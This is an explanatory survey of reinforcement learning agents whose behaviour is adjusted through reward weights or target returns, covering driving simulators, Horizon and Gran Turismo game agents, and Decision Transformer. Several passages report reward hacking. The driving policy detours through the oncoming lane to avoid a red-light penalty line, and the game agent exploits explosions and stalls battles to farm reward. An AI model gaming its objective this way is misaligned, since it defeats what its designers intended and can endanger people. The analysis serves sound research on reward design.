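| Longest6, Tartu | 23 | 2.82 | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| Longest6, Gigaflow | 92 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.08 |

The Tartu policy hit other vehicles about as rarely as Gigaflow's did, but it committed far more traffic violations. It also failed to finish many routes. When stopped vehicles blocked the way to a waypoint, for example, it sometimes turned off in another direction.

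This combination of settings was very rare in training. All six weights fall in the top tenth of their ranges in about one drive in 3 million. The Transformer's 57 years of experience equal roughly 60 million 30-second drives, so only about 20 would have been with all six weights that high. This rarity may matter less than it seems, since the off-road curve is flat over most of its range, but nobody has measured whether the other curves flatten too.

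The researchers believe that some failures came from unfamiliar roads. The policy had never trained on CARLA's maps, and it sometimes stopped halfway through tight turns there even when it had room to finish. Other results also suggest that training on varied roads matters. Cornelisse and colleagues trained policies without human data and tested them among recorded human drivers. The policies had at-fault collisions in 46% of scenes after training on 10 maps and in 4% after training on 10,000.

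Another possible cause is the difficulty of learning many driving styles at once. Sisask and colleagues did not train a policy without adjustable weights for comparison, but *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026) includes that comparison. An ordinary self-play policy had a goal score of 99.29%, while a version with three Gigaflow-style weights as inputs had a score of 94.70%. Some of this gap may be due to the weights used in the test, because a driver with a low goal weight has less reason to reach its goal.

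Even at the maximum off-road weight, the Tartu policy sometimes hit the edge of the road. Of 56 failures the researchers inspected in Waymax, 18% happened because the car drove too close to the edge, and another 14% because it turned away too sharply and its rear end swung into the edge. Training with an even higher weight would probably not prevent these accidents, because the policy was already heavily penalised for hitting the edge but lacked the skill to avoid it every time.

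### How the policy got past red lights

Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 of the Transformer's red-light violations in CARLA. They estimate that about 84% occurred because training and the test defined violations differently. In training, a car lost points if any part of it touched a stop line while the light was red. CARLA also counts a violation if the light turns red after the car has crossed the line but before it has fully entered the intersection. The training reward did not penalise this.

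The other 16% were reward hacking, which means collecting reward in a way the designer did not intend. In the Tartu simulator, a red light is only a coloured line across the lane entering the intersection. The line doesn't extend across the oncoming lane, so the policy sometimes avoided the penalty by swerving into that lane and driving around the line through the intersection.

A higher red-light weight would not have stopped the policy from doing this. Suppose that waiting at the light costs a driver 0.4 points in delayed rewards and the detour costs 0.25, while crossing the line costs the red-light weight $w$. The driver will choose the cheapest option:

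- If $w$ is below 0.25, it crosses the line.
- If $w$ is above 0.25, it takes the detour.

The car never waits at the light, even when the weight $w$ is 100. Raising $w$ only changes how the car runs the light, and the new way may be more dangerous because the car drives towards oncoming traffic.

In the tests, the policy took the detour even with the weight on lane direction at its maximum. This weight could discourage the detour because it penalises the detour itself. At the maximum weight, a car facing against traffic loses about 0.25 points per second, assuming that the simulator compares the car's direction with that of the lane it is in. A one-second detour would then lose as many points as one waypoint earns.

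### Rules that had no reward

The Tartu policy also had no reward for stopping at stop signs. The city's map marks stop signs and yield signs with the same kind of line, and yield signs are much more common in Tartu, so the researchers treated every such line as a yield line and did not penalise cars for crossing it. None of the eight inputs could make the policy stop at an empty intersection, because stopping there only delayed its rewards.

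The researchers watched 117 stop-sign violations in CARLA. In 62%, the car had no other vehicle to interact with. In 24%, the car stopped to let another vehicle pass, but did so before or after the sign. In the remaining 14%, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. The policy had therefore learned from the collision penalty to give way when a crash was likely, which is only part of what a stop sign requires.

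To test whether the policy used the lines, the researchers set up 63 encounters in which two cars would collide if neither slowed down. One car was on a main road and the other was on a side road with a line in front of it. The cars never collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of the encounters even though it had priority. When the researchers hid the lines from the policy, the outcome changed in only one encounter. The policy had received the lines as an input throughout training, but it had apparently learned to ignore them because they had no effect on its reward.

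The car treated pedestrians similarly. It stopped in 39% of the 64 scenes where a person was waiting at a crosswalk. When the person was already crossing, it stopped in 14% of scenes, drove over the crosswalk behind them in 71%, and drove across in front of them in 15%. Passing behind someone avoids a collision, so the policy did not need to stop, although a human driver would normally be expected to.

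The car did learn to follow some traffic rules without a dedicated reward. In 128 scenes, it started in the wrong lane for a required turn, and in 127 of them it moved to the correct lane before turning. Changing lanes presumably helped the car reach the next waypoint without hitting anyone, so the existing rewards already encouraged it.

### What a weight can and can't change

A setting changes how much a term counts in the reward, but not what the term describes. The red-light term described touching a particular line, while the researchers wanted cars to wait. Avoiding the line requires waiting only if every route through the intersection crosses it. Emerge Lab's *PufferDrive 2.0* argues that, with enough data and feedback, reinforcement learning can in principle optimise "any precisely specified objective", and the Tartu policy's detour does well on the objective it was given because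 it avoids the line.

If the car breaks a rule because the penalty is too small compared with the benefit, a higher weight should help. If the car has found a way to avoid the penalty, or no penalty exists, someone has to change the reward and retrain the policy. A user can plot the response curve for the violation to tell these cases apart. If the curve levels off while violations are still common, a higher weight is unlikely to fix them. The cause could still be either a missing reward or a lack of skill, so the user also has to watch what the car does, as the researchers did.

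Gigaflow's results complicate this explanation. Its policy committed almost no red-light violations in CARLA. Sisask and colleagues point out that its traffic lights and red-light penalty appear to have been very similar, but they don't explain the difference in results. A stronger penalty for driving against traffic doesn't seem to be the reason. At maximum settings and 10 m/s, Gigaflow deducts about 0.28 points per second for this, close to the Tartu figure, but reaching a waypoint earns four times as much in Gigaflow. Gigaflow's policy was also larger, had far more experience and trained on variants of CARLA's own maps. Its stop lines may have covered the road differently. No experiment has tested these possible causes separately.

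The stop-sign comparison is also uncertain. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues mention a penalty for running stop signs in their main text, but the detailed list of rewards in their appendix includes one only for red lights, not stop signs. A stop-sign penalty would explain Gigaflow's low rate of violations, but if there wasn't one, its policy learned to stop for some other reason.

Sisask and colleagues suggest training larger models for longer and adding new rewards. One would penalise driving through an intersection on red, whichever lane the car used, and another could penalise passing pedestrians who are waiting to cross. Yielding at a line is harder to specify, because they have not found a general way to compute whether a car has yielded. For behaviour like yielding, they suggest combining self-play with human driving data, as Cornelisse and colleagues did.

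## Game agents that play in a requested style

People play a video game in many different ways, so a studio that tests its game with software agents needs them to do the same. An agent trained only to win is of limited use because it tends to find one good strategy and repeat it. *Configurable Agent With Reward As Input* (Le Pelletier de Woillemont, Labory and Corruble, 2022) described an early solution from the game company Ubisoft, which the researchers had first presented at a conference in 2021. Their agent, CARI, took its reward coefficients as input, so a single policy could produce a continuous range of play styles.

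A tester still has to find out which coefficients correspond to which players. *UBCL* (2025), which presents a later framework for controllable game agents, points out that nothing connects CARI's coefficients to data on how people play, so it is hard to reproduce a particular human style. Ubisoft's next agent, CARMI, took measurements of play as its input instead of reward coefficients. According to *Automated Play-Testing through RL Based Human-Like Play-Styles Generation* (2022), CARMI could imitate players' styles on levels it had not seen, using only summary data about the players.

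Capobianco and colleagues at Sony applied the idea behind CARI to two large commercial games that run in real time. In Horizon Forbidden West, the agent controls Aloy, a hunter who fights robotic beasts with bows, traps and a spear. In Gran Turismo 7, the agent races cars. The researchers call these agents coachable because a user can change the agents' behaviour during a game.

### A fixed task with adjustable styles

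The reward at each step has a part that never changes and a part that depends on the settings:

$$r = r_{\text{task}}(s, a) + \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\, g_i(s, a; \xi_i).$$

Here $g_i$ is the reward for style $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. Some styles have a parameter $\xi_i$, such as a distance or a desired step length, which the user can also set.

In Horizon, the task reward gives points for damaging the enemy and deducts 500 if Aloy dies or leaves the combat area. It also deducts small amounts for things like letting the enemy go off screen. There are 18 style weights: one for close combat (melee), one for traps, six for particular weapons, seven for effects such as fire and frost, and three for removing particular kinds of parts from the machines.

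A positive weight encourages a style, a negative one discourages it, and zero does neither. Zero is useful when styles overlap. A user who wants Aloy to shoot parts off a machine can raise the weight for parts and leave the weapon weights at zero, so that Aloy can use whichever weapon works best. If every weight had to be positive or negative, the request would also push her towards or away from each weapon.

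The same weight can be large for one style and small for another. The highest weight in training was 30 for the Icestorm Boltblaster, 7.5 for melee and 0.3 for the Skykiller, which throws explosive spikes. With all weights at zero, the agent did an average of 1,917 points of damage per battle with the Skykiller and 3 with the Boltblaster. The agent probably needs a much larger reward to use a weapon it would otherwise ignore. To put the inputs on a common scale, the researchers divided each weight by the largest absolute value in its range before passing it to the network.

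The agent receives data from the game engine rather than images, and it chooses buttons and joystick positions five times a second. Training took about three days on one graphics processor, with 100 processes running the game to gather experience.

### Practising one style at a time

The designer has to decide which combinations of the 18 weights the agent will practise. Capobianco and colleagues drew new weights for each battle in one of three ways:

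- In 3% of battles, all the weights were zero.
- In 10%, they drew every weight independently from its range.
- In the other 87%, they picked one style at random, drew its weight from its range and set the rest to zero.

Drawing all the weights independently in every battle significantly reduced both the win rate and the match between behaviour and request. Most weights have a range that runs from a small negative number to a much larger positive one, so independent draws make about 17 of the 18 weights positive in a typical battle. The agent then earns points for hitting the machine with a spear, luring it into traps and using six different weapons in the same fight, so it has little chance to learn what any one weight does.

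Drawing the weights independently also almost never produces requests like those in the tests, which had only one active style. If a weight counts as near zero when it falls in an interval covering a tenth of its range, the chance that 17 weights are all near zero is $0.1^{17}$. The comparison therefore favours training on one style at a time. Independent draws might do better if users usually combined many styles.

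Drawing inputs independently is less of a problem when there are fewer of them. The simulated humanoid in the same study had two style inputs, one for step length and one for which of three arm poses to use. The researchers drew them independently, and the humanoid learned to meet about 95% of requests of each type. Any pose is compatible with any step length, so the two inputs never conflicted during training.

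The researchers also tried giving the active style the same weight in every training battle. The agent did worse than when the weight varied, even though the fixed weight was the one they later used to test it. They attribute the difference to the greater variety of training with varying weights.

### Rescoring a battle under other styles

If the agent practises one style at a time, each of 18 styles gets only about 5% of the battles. Relabelling lets the agent use a battle fought in one style to learn about the others as well.

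Suppose Aloy does 300 points of damage with the Skykiller during a battle in which only the trap weight is active. The task reward is 0.03 per point of damage, which gives 9, and the trap style adds nothing. A Skykiller weight of 0.3 would have added $0.3 \times 300 = 90$ to the reward, and a weight of −0.3 would have subtracted 90. The reward can be recalculated without running the game again, because the recorded damage is the same under every setting.

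The agent must also estimate what would happen after the shot under the new weights. For a recorded move from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$, the value network $Q$ learns from the target

$$y = r_{w'}(s, a) + \gamma\, Q(s', a', w'), \qquad a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s', w'),$$

where $w'$ is the new list of weights. This is a simplified form, because the real network predicts a distribution of returns. The record supplies only the result of one action. The current policy then chooses the next action $a'$ under the new weights, so it doesn't matter that Aloy actually went on to set a trap.

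Capobianco and colleagues call their version task impersonation. Each time they take a recorded step from memory, they train on it once with its original weights and four times with new weights drawn from the same distribution used for new battles. This keeps the full range of settings in training, unlike the relabelling that narrowed the hopping robot's range.

Without relabelling, the agent won significantly fewer battles against the two hardest enemies and followed the requested styles less closely. One extra set of weights per step was better than none but gave a lower win rate than four. The racing and humanoid agents learned without relabelling, so not every adjustable agent needs it.

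### How closely the agent followed requests

To test the Horizon agent, Capobianco and colleagues trained five policies from different random starting points. Each policy fought 19 kinds of enemy in three locations under 20 requests, ten times per combination, for a total of 57,000 battles across the five policies. The requests were the 18 styles, a default with every weight at zero, and one that discouraged the Skykiller. The team set the active weight to about 95% of its limit.

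When a type of damage was requested, the agent usually dealt mostly that type. Average melee damage per battle rose from 0.1 points by default to 1,772 when requested, against machines with an average of 2,747 points of health. When one of the six weapons was requested, it dealt at least 98% of the damage. Discouraging use of the Skykiller cut its damage from 1,917 points to 25, and the agent still won 97% of its battles.

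The researchers then chose five styles in which the agent either won relatively rarely or matched the request poorly, and trained a specialist for each. In the table, the style score is the share of damage done in the requested way, except for canisters, where it is the share of the enemy's canisters that Aloy removed.

| Requested style | Style score, adjustable agent | Style score, specialist | Battles won, adjustable agent | Battles won, specialist |
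|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melee | 0.90 | 0.92 | 83% | 86% |
| Traps | 0.98 | 0.99 | 92% | 95% |
| Icestorm Boltblaster | 1.00 | 1.00 | 88% | 91% |
| Shock | 0.41 | 0.56 | 99% | 71% |
| Canister removal | 0.37 | 0.34 | 96% | 65% |

For the first three styles, the specialists' win rate was only three percentage points higher than the adjustable agent's. Most of the drop in wins from fighting with a spear therefore comes from the style itself rather than from having to learn 18 styles. The canister specialist did worse than the adjustable agent on both measures. The researchers suggest that learning other styles gave the adjustable agent more varied experience and more useful internal features. The shock specialist followed its style more closely than the adjustable agent but lost far more battles, so neither was clearly better.

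An agent can respond to a style request and still get a low style score. For the shock style, damage counts only while the machine is stunned by electricity, so the damage Aloy does while building up that effect with suitable ammunition is excluded. Once the machine is stunned, she often switches to a more powerful weapon. The five policies favoured different weapons at this point, so the same request could look different depending on the training run.

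A user who wants some spear fighting without losing most battles can also choose an intermediate melee weight. Raising the weight increased the share of melee damage but lowered the win rate from nearly 100% to 40%. That 40% is hard to reconcile with the table, which shows an 83% win rate with the melee weight at 95% of its limit. The lower figure may come from tougher enemies. Either way, users would have to measure the trade-off against the enemies they care about.

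### Changing the request during a battle

Capobianco and colleagues kept the weights fixed throughout each training battle, then tested whether users could change them mid-battle. When the enemy's health fell below half, they switched the request from one weapon to another. They tried every pair of the six weapons against all 19 enemies.

On average, the agent selected the new weapon after 3.5 steps, or 0.7 seconds. It then did nearly all its damage with that weapon and won almost every battle. The Doom agent could also respond to new goals during play.

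Switching weapons is an easy case, because Aloy carries all six and can change at any moment. A driving agent that has worn out its tyres can't restore them when the user raises the weight on saving tyres. The test doesn't show how well agents handle a change when their earlier actions have limited their options.

### Requests met in unexpected ways

When the user requested part removal, the agent removed about twice as many parts as it did in other styles. The researchers rewarded the agent for each part removed, whether Aloy detached or destroyed it. The agent learned to fire the Skykiller's explosive ammunition, which often removed several parts in one blast. The researchers call this strategy crude, but it earned the reward they had defined.

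Explosions also weakened the user's control over which parts came off. The agent's scores under the three part-removal styles were strongly correlated, probably because an explosion aimed at a canister can also destroy the shield next to it. Raising the weight on canisters would not make the agent more precise as long as explosions earned the full reward. The designer could reward only detached parts, or penalise removing other kinds of part.

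The part-removal reward also led to timeouts against the weakest machine, the Burrower. Removing a part earned as much reward as doing 1,000 points of damage to that type of part. The Burrower had only 95 points of health, so killing it was worth little compared with removing a part first. Of 1,140 battles against Burrowers, 57 reached the 20-minute limit. The researchers think the agent was following the machine around, looking for the perfect shot. Stronger machines had more health, so the damage needed to kill them was worth more relative to removing parts, and battles against most of them rarely timed out.

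The Specter Prime, which had the most health of any machine, was an exception with 66 timeouts. The researchers explain the timeouts only for the three weakest machines. Fights against the Specter Prime may take longer because it is so tough. A designer who tested only strong enemies could attribute every timeout to long fights and miss the problem with the reward.

### Racing with adjustable margins

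In Gran Turismo, Capobianco and colleagues controlled aggressiveness with two distances instead of a reward weight. The user sets how much room the agent should leave lengthwise, from 0 to 2 metres, and sideways, from 0 to 1 metre. For each nearby opponent, the agent receives the penalty

$$P = \min(0,\ d_{\text{lon}} - \xi_{\text{lon}}) + \min(0,\ d_{\text{lat}} - \xi_{\text{lat}}),$$

where $d_{\text{lon}}$ and $d_{\text{lat}}$ are the actual gaps between the cars and $\xi_{\text{lon}}$ and $\xi_{\text{lat}}$ are the user's margins.

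If the cars are side by side, with a lengthwise gap of zero and a sideways gap of 0.4 metres, and the margins are 0.5 metres lengthwise and 0.75 metres sideways, the penalty is $-0.5 - 0.35 = -0.85$. If the user lowers the sideways margin to 0.25 metres, the sideways gap exceeds it, so the sideways part of the penalty is zero and the total shrinks to −0.5. The smaller penalty gives the agent a stronger incentive to try passing.

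The penalty starts before the cars touch, so the agent can learn from it without crashing. The agent can still enter the penalty zone if the place it expects to gain is worth more than the penalty.

The researchers tested the margins in four-lap races between five identical cars, repeated with 50 car models. In some races, the two cars with adjusted margins started near the back. With smaller sideways margins, they overtook more often and won more races, but also collided more often. In other races they started at the front, where smaller margins helped them block opponents and keep their positions, again with more collisions. Larger margins produced fewer collisions, overtakes and wins.

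A user would expect this result, but it came from settings that training had not fully covered. In training, every car in a race had the same margins, so an agent's setting and its opponents' behaviour varied together, whereas in the tests the opponents had their own margins.

Two other weights penalise fuel use and tyre wear. The researchers measured each effect separately, since either can be turned off in the game. At the strongest settings, the car could go up to 60% longer before a pit stop, but each lap took two to three seconds more.

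Whether this is worthwhile depends on the race. Suppose a set of tyres normally lasts 10 laps. At the strongest setting it would last 16, so the driver could finish a 16-lap race without stopping but would lose 32 to 48 seconds by driving more slowly. That would save time overall only if a stop took longer. In a 12-lap race, the tyres need to last only 20% longer, so a lower weight might be enough and would probably slow the driver less.

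To learn this trade-off, the agent had to drive on worn tyres and with different amounts of fuel. The researchers therefore started training races with up to 75% of the tyres' life already gone and the tank anywhere from nearly empty to full.

They also extended the ranges of these weights slightly below zero. A tyre weight could range from −60 to 12,000, with negative values rewarding wear. They did this because agents trained only on zero and positive weights could settle on an average that partly satisfied both, instead of learning distinct behaviours at different settings. For a separate demonstration of drifting, they weighted how far the tyres slipped sideways and lengthwise, again including some negative values. The agent learned to drift and to spin the car through full circles.

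### Requests and enemies beyond training

In training, the Horizon agent fought one enemy at a time, drawn from a set of 19. Capobianco and colleagues also tested it against three enemies it had never fought and against pairs of its toughest opponents.

| Enemy | In training? | Style score | Battles won |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Thunderjaw | Yes | 0.77 | 75% |
| One Specter Prime | Yes | 0.79 | 93% |
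| Stormbird | No | 0.71 | 89% |
| Tremortusk | No | 0.76 | 88% |
| Dreadwing | No | 0.77 | 95% |
| Two Thunderjaws | No | 0.69 | 23% |
| Two Specter Primes | No | 0.74 | 33% |

The agent handled the new machines well, including the Dreadwing, which flies. None of the 19 machines used in training could fly.

Against pairs of Thunderjaws, the agent won far fewer battles but followed its requested style almost as closely as before. A user who looked only at the style score would therefore have little warning that the agent was losing more often. Fighting two machines at once is harder for any player, so the lower win rate isn't clear evidence of poor generalisation. If the agent fought two Thunderjaws one after the other, with full health each time, it would win both fights about $0.75^2 = 56\%$ of the time. An agent trained on pairs would be a better comparison, but the researchers didn't report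 one.

They also activated two styles at once, each time pairing a weapon or trap with an effect it could produce. The requested weapon or trap did the most damage in its group in 15 of the 16 combinations, and the requested effect did the most in its group in 12. In the remaining cases, the requested option came second.

These failures ranged from near misses to large ones. When asked for the Skykiller and fire, the agent did 1,100 points of damage with another weapon and 1,049 with the Skykiller. When asked for traps and shock, it did 974 points of damage to machines affected by acid and only 469 to stunned ones. A user who checked only whether the requested option was in the top two would not notice this difference.

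The combinations were new in that training almost never included requests with exactly two active styles. But the agent had some practice with several active styles at once, because all the weights varied independently in a tenth of training battles. The researchers also left out conflicting pairs, such as two different weapons. They expect the agent to favour whichever style brings more reward in such cases, so it might not split its effort according to the weights.

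### Learning other objectives from one task's experience

Unlike Sony's agent, which gathers experience under many settings, the agent in *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel, 2026) always acts to maximise a single main reward, called the nominal objective. It learns about other rewards entirely by relabelling its experience.

Some of the other rewards are copies of the main reward with its coefficients multiplied by random factors, typically between a quarter and four. The rest come from related tasks with the same simulated body. For example, a simulated dog learning to run can rescore its movements under the rewards for standing, walking and trotting, which differ only in the target speed.

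Nauman and colleagues mainly aim to learn the nominal task faster, and describe adjustable behaviour as a secondary capability. The policy still needs information about which reward applies. Performance fell by up to 40% when they rescored the experience without providing it.

The paper also tests whether users can adjust the finished policy by changing its input, without further training. A simulated cheetah that had always tried to run as fast as possible received target speeds from 0 to 12. A hopping robot received target heights, and a walking humanoid received different penalties for effort. According to the paper, the agents adjusted their speed, height and effort about as well as agents that had also gathered experience under the alternative rewards.

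A cheetah trained to sprint can also learn to run slowly, probably because it moved slowly and clumsily early in training. The steps recorded then can later earn reward under a slow target speed.

Another comparison measured performance on the nominal objective and on the alternatives. The scores below are averaged over training, so they also reflect how quickly each method learned. PCC is a method designed for several objectives.

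| Simulated body | Ordinary agent: nominal / alternative | Reward-conditioned agent: nominal / alternative | PCC: nominal / alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 790 / 240 | 828 / 633 | 807 / 797 |
| Dog | 420 / 162 | 441 / 324 | 238 / 230 |
| Humanoid | 99 / 48 | 154 / 130 | 138 / 136 |

The reward-conditioned agent scored two to three times as much as an ordinary agent on the alternative objectives, and it did best of the three agents on every nominal objective. However, its alternative scores were 16% to 27% below its nominal ones, while PCC did almost equally well on both. PCC did much better than the reward-conditioned agent on the walker's alternative objectives and slightly better on the humanoid's, but it learned the dog tasks poorly.

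An agent whose experience all comes from one objective can be expected to do worse on the alternatives. Nauman and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may struggle to learn behaviour that seldom occurs while it pursues the main task. If Aloy fought every training battle from a distance, she could learn from relabelling that a spear would have earned more points, but she would have few recorded examples of how to use one safely. Sony's method avoids this by having the agent fight some battles with a high melee weight, but this takes up battles that it could have spent on the main objective.

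Agents had more difficulty with larger changes of task. The researchers also trained simulated humanoids on tasks such as walking, crawling and clearing hurdles, then switched the input to another task's reward. Without further training, the agent reached at most about 40% of the optimal score, even for the best pairs of tasks. After another 250,000 training steps on the new task, it reached up to 90%.

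Capobianco and colleagues warn that an agent may learn well at one setting and generalise poorly to another, and that control is reliable only within the regions covered by training. The cheetah results are consistent with this, because its alternative rewards were part of training. The cheetah had never acted under a target speed of 3, but it had rescored its experience under that target many times. Adjusting "without further training" therefore means that the user doesn't have to retrain the agent, not that the agent can handle a reward that wasn't part of its training.

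In the main version of Nauman and colleagues' method, the network learns a separate code for each alternative reward on a finite list. Users can't directly request a reward that isn't on the list, because it has no code. Their version for agents that learn from images takes the numbers themselves as input, as Sony's agents do, so users can enter values that weren't on a list.

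## Agents asked for a particular score

A policy that takes a target score as an input learns from recorded episodes, each labelled with its score. In a game, a user could ask for 100 points to get a strong opponent, or 20 to get a weak one.

Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues described an early version of this approach in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Their network receives a desired return and predicts the action, the reverse of an ordinary value network, which predicts the return from an action. Their network also receives a number of steps, so a command specifies how much reward to collect and how soon. *All You Need Is Supervised Learning* (2022) points out that without the command, this method is plain imitation.

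Srivastava and colleagues illustrate the idea with a tiny problem. The agent starts in a state with two possible actions. Action 1 earns 2 points and leads to a second state, where the only action loses 1 point. Action 2 earns 1 point and ends the episode.

| State | Desired return | Steps allowed | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| First | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| First | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Second | −1 | 1 | 3 |

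The agent can earn a return of 1 in one step or two, and the correct first action depends on how many steps the user requests.

With more experience, a program could fill in such a table by counting:

$$\pi(a \mid s, R, h) = \frac{N_a(s, R, h)}{N(s, R, h)},$$

where $N$ is the number of recorded stretches of $h$ steps that start in state $s$ and earn $R$, and $N_a$ counts those that begin with action $a$. Most combinations of state, return and time never occur in the records, so the researchers trained a neural network to estimate these fractions.

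### Training and use step by step

The best-known version is from Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*. It uses a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and learns from a fixed set of recorded episodes. Training has three steps:

1. For each moment in an episode, add up the rewards from then until the end. This is the remaining return, $\hat{R}_t$.
2. Write the episode as a sequence of remaining returns, states and actions: $\hat{R}_1, s_1, a_1, \hat{R}_2, s_2, a_2, \dots$
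3. Train the network to predict each action from what precedes it in the sequence, looking back a limited number of steps. In three of the four Atari games the researchers tested, the limit was 30.

To use the finished policy, a user chooses a target return. The network receives it with the first observation and picks an action. The program then subtracts the resulting reward from the target and passes the remainder to the network with the next observation. This process repeats until the episode ends.

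Suppose a recorded episode earned rewards of 3, 0 and 7, so its remaining returns were 10, 7 and 7. If a user asks for 10 and the agent earns 3 on its first step, the target must fall to 7. Otherwise the network would receive a request for 10 more points when the recorded agent had only 7 left to collect. Upside-down reinforcement learning makes the same subtraction and also reduces the number of steps left by one.

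Like the Doom agent, Decision Transformer never learns from its own estimates, which helps keep training stable. On a set of simulated robot tasks where an expert scores 100, Decision Transformer averaged 74.7. Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), a leading method that estimates values, averaged 63.9, and plain imitation averaged 46.4. Results on Atari games were mixed, with Decision Transformer beating CQL at Breakout but scoring 15 to CQL's 104 at Qbert.

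Much of Decision Transformer's advantage over plain imitation may come from concentrating on the better episodes. Chen and colleagues found that when data was plentiful, imitating only the best episodes could work about as well, although choosing how many to keep requires testing several cut-offs. The transformer itself may not matter much. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, reports that Emmons and colleagues matched Decision Transformer on most of the robot tasks with a small, simple network that took the same target return.

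The 2021 blog post *Just Ask for Generalization* argues for training an agent on bad episodes as well as good ones, then asking it for the best behaviour. One of its examples is AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft. AlphaStar's developers got better results by imitating players of all levels, with each player's skill as an input, than by imitating experts alone.

Discarding bad episodes also narrows the range of requests that a policy can follow. Srivastava and colleagues collected new episodes by repeatedly asking their agent for scores slightly above its recent best, and kept only the best episodes for training. They warn that the finished agent may not reliably follow requests for low scores, because it saw such scores only early in training.

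### When a high score came from luck

Suppose an episode consists of a single choice. Action A always pays 5. Action B pays 10 with probability 0.2 and −5 otherwise, so its average is $0.2 \times 10 + 0.8 \times (-5) = -2$. By Bayes' rule, a policy that learns which action accompanied a return of $R$ will choose action $a$ with probability

$$\pi(a \mid s, R) = \frac{\pi_0(a \mid s)\, P(R \mid s, a)}{\sum_b \pi_0(b \mid s)\, P(R \mid s, b)},$$

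where $\pi_0(a \mid s)$ is how often the recorded agent took that action. If the user asks for 10, A drops out because it never pays 10. The policy therefore always chooses B, even if B was rare in the data.

| Requested return | Action chosen | Average return achieved |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | B | −2 |
| 5 | A | 5 |
| 10 | B | −2 |

Asking the agent for a score of 10 instead of 5 lowers its average score by 7 points. More data or a larger network wouldn't help, because B did precede every score of 10, and the formula leaves out the episodes in which B lost. This problem doesn't arise when chance doesn't affect the results of actions, since repeating the actions that led to a score then produces that score again.

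Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, demonstrated the failure with a similar game. It had three actions, which the recorded agent chose equally often over 100,000 steps. One always paid 1 and the other two were gambles that lost on average. One of the gambles averaged −2.5 but sometimes paid 1. Of the episodes that paid 1, a third came from this gamble and two thirds from the safe action. A policy asked for 1 should therefore average

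$$\tfrac{1}{3} \times (-2.5) + \tfrac{2}{3} \times 1 \approx -0.17.$$

The trained policy did about this badly, averaging −0.02 even at its best target, while CQL learned to take the safe action every time and scored 1. Paster and colleagues note that most of the usual test problems, including the Atari games and simulated robots, involve little or no randomness, so good results on them had hidden the weakness.

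### Asking for an average instead

Their remedy, ESPER, labels each episode with the average return of similar behaviour rather than the return it actually got. In the example with A and B, every A episode would get the label 5 and every B episode −2. No episode would have the label 10, so a user could see that 10 was not an available target.

Grouping similar behaviour is harder in long episodes, because chance events affect what the agent does next. ESPER handles this in three stages:

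1. A network sorts the episodes into groups. Its training favours groups that help predict the agent's actions and penalises groups that help predict how the environment will respond.
2. A second network estimates the average return of each group.
3. The policy learns to predict actions from the state and this average.

The penalty in the first stage keeps lucky episodes from forming their own group. If one group contained only episodes with winning gambles, knowing an episode's group would reveal in advance that its gamble would win.

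The researchers also tested ESPER on two board games. In Connect Four, the opponent played perfectly except that it had a 20% chance of failing to block the rightmost column. Half of the training games came from a nearly perfect player and half from one that played only in that column and relied on the opponent's mistake to win. In a shortened version of the sliding-tile puzzle 2048, new tiles appeared at random and the agent earned 1 point for building a tile worth 128. The table gives each method's best average score, where 1 is perfect.

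| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The size of ESPER's advantage in Connect Four is uncertain because the paper's results table lists 0.80 for Decision Transformer, but its text says the policy could not exceed 0.2. A simpler network with the same kind of target scored 0.24.

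ESPER's scores also stayed closer to the requests. In 2048, users could make it win anywhere from 30% to 80% of games by changing the target. Decision Transformer won at most about 60%, and training it on all 5 million steps of data instead of 5% of them did not improve its performance. In the gambling game, ESPER could produce average scores from −5 to 1, while Decision Transformer's average did not follow the target.

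ESPER depends on predicting how the environment responds, so it may fail where those responses are hard to predict. Its training can also be sensitive to technical settings, and different runs can produce different groups. In an environment without chance, it should reduce to ordinary return conditioning. On nine robot datasets, the two methods performed similarly overall.

Users could also ask for a range of scores. Ashley, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Relative Return Policies With Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on commands that specify how the return should compare with a given number. The agents learned to follow these commands in a simple choice problem and a pole-balancing task.

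In the example with A and B, suppose the recorded agent chose both actions equally often and the user asks for at least 5. A always reaches that score and B reaches it a fifth of the time, so the policy picks A with probability $1 / 1.2 \approx 83\%$ and averages about 3.8 points. This is much better than the −2 it averages when asked for exactly 10, but worse than the 5 it gets when asked for exactly 5. If the user asks for at least 10, the policy still picks B every time.

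### Targets that no recorded episode reached

A different problem arises when the target is higher than any return in the data. If the user asks for 50 in the same example, the formula becomes zero divided by zero, because neither action has ever produced that return. The network still outputs an action, but, as Rawat points out, its training doesn't constrain which one.

An attainable target can also become unattainable during an episode. Suppose the choice between A and B comes up twice, and a user asks for a total of 15. The agent can reach 15 by choosing A once and winning with B once. If it chooses B first and loses, subtracting the reward raises the remaining target to $15 - (-5) = 20$, but the second choice can yield at most 10.

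Srivastava and colleagues ran into this problem in LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing where negative rewards could push the target too high. When testing the agent, they capped the target at an estimate of the highest possible return. This prevents absurd targets, but a single cap for the whole task can still be too high for a particular situation.

An agent could sometimes reach a score that no recorded episode reached. Suppose one episode earned 10 in its first half and nothing in its second, while another earned nothing and then 10. If both passed through the same state at half-time, an agent could combine the good halves and earn 20. But a target of 20 is unfamiliar at the start. Asking for 10 doesn't get the agent to 20 either, because if it earns 10 in the first half, its remaining target is zero, which matches the bad second half.

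Combining parts of episodes in this way is called stitching. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls difficulty with stitching the central limitation of Decision Transformer and covers variants that address it, such as QDT and Elastic DT.

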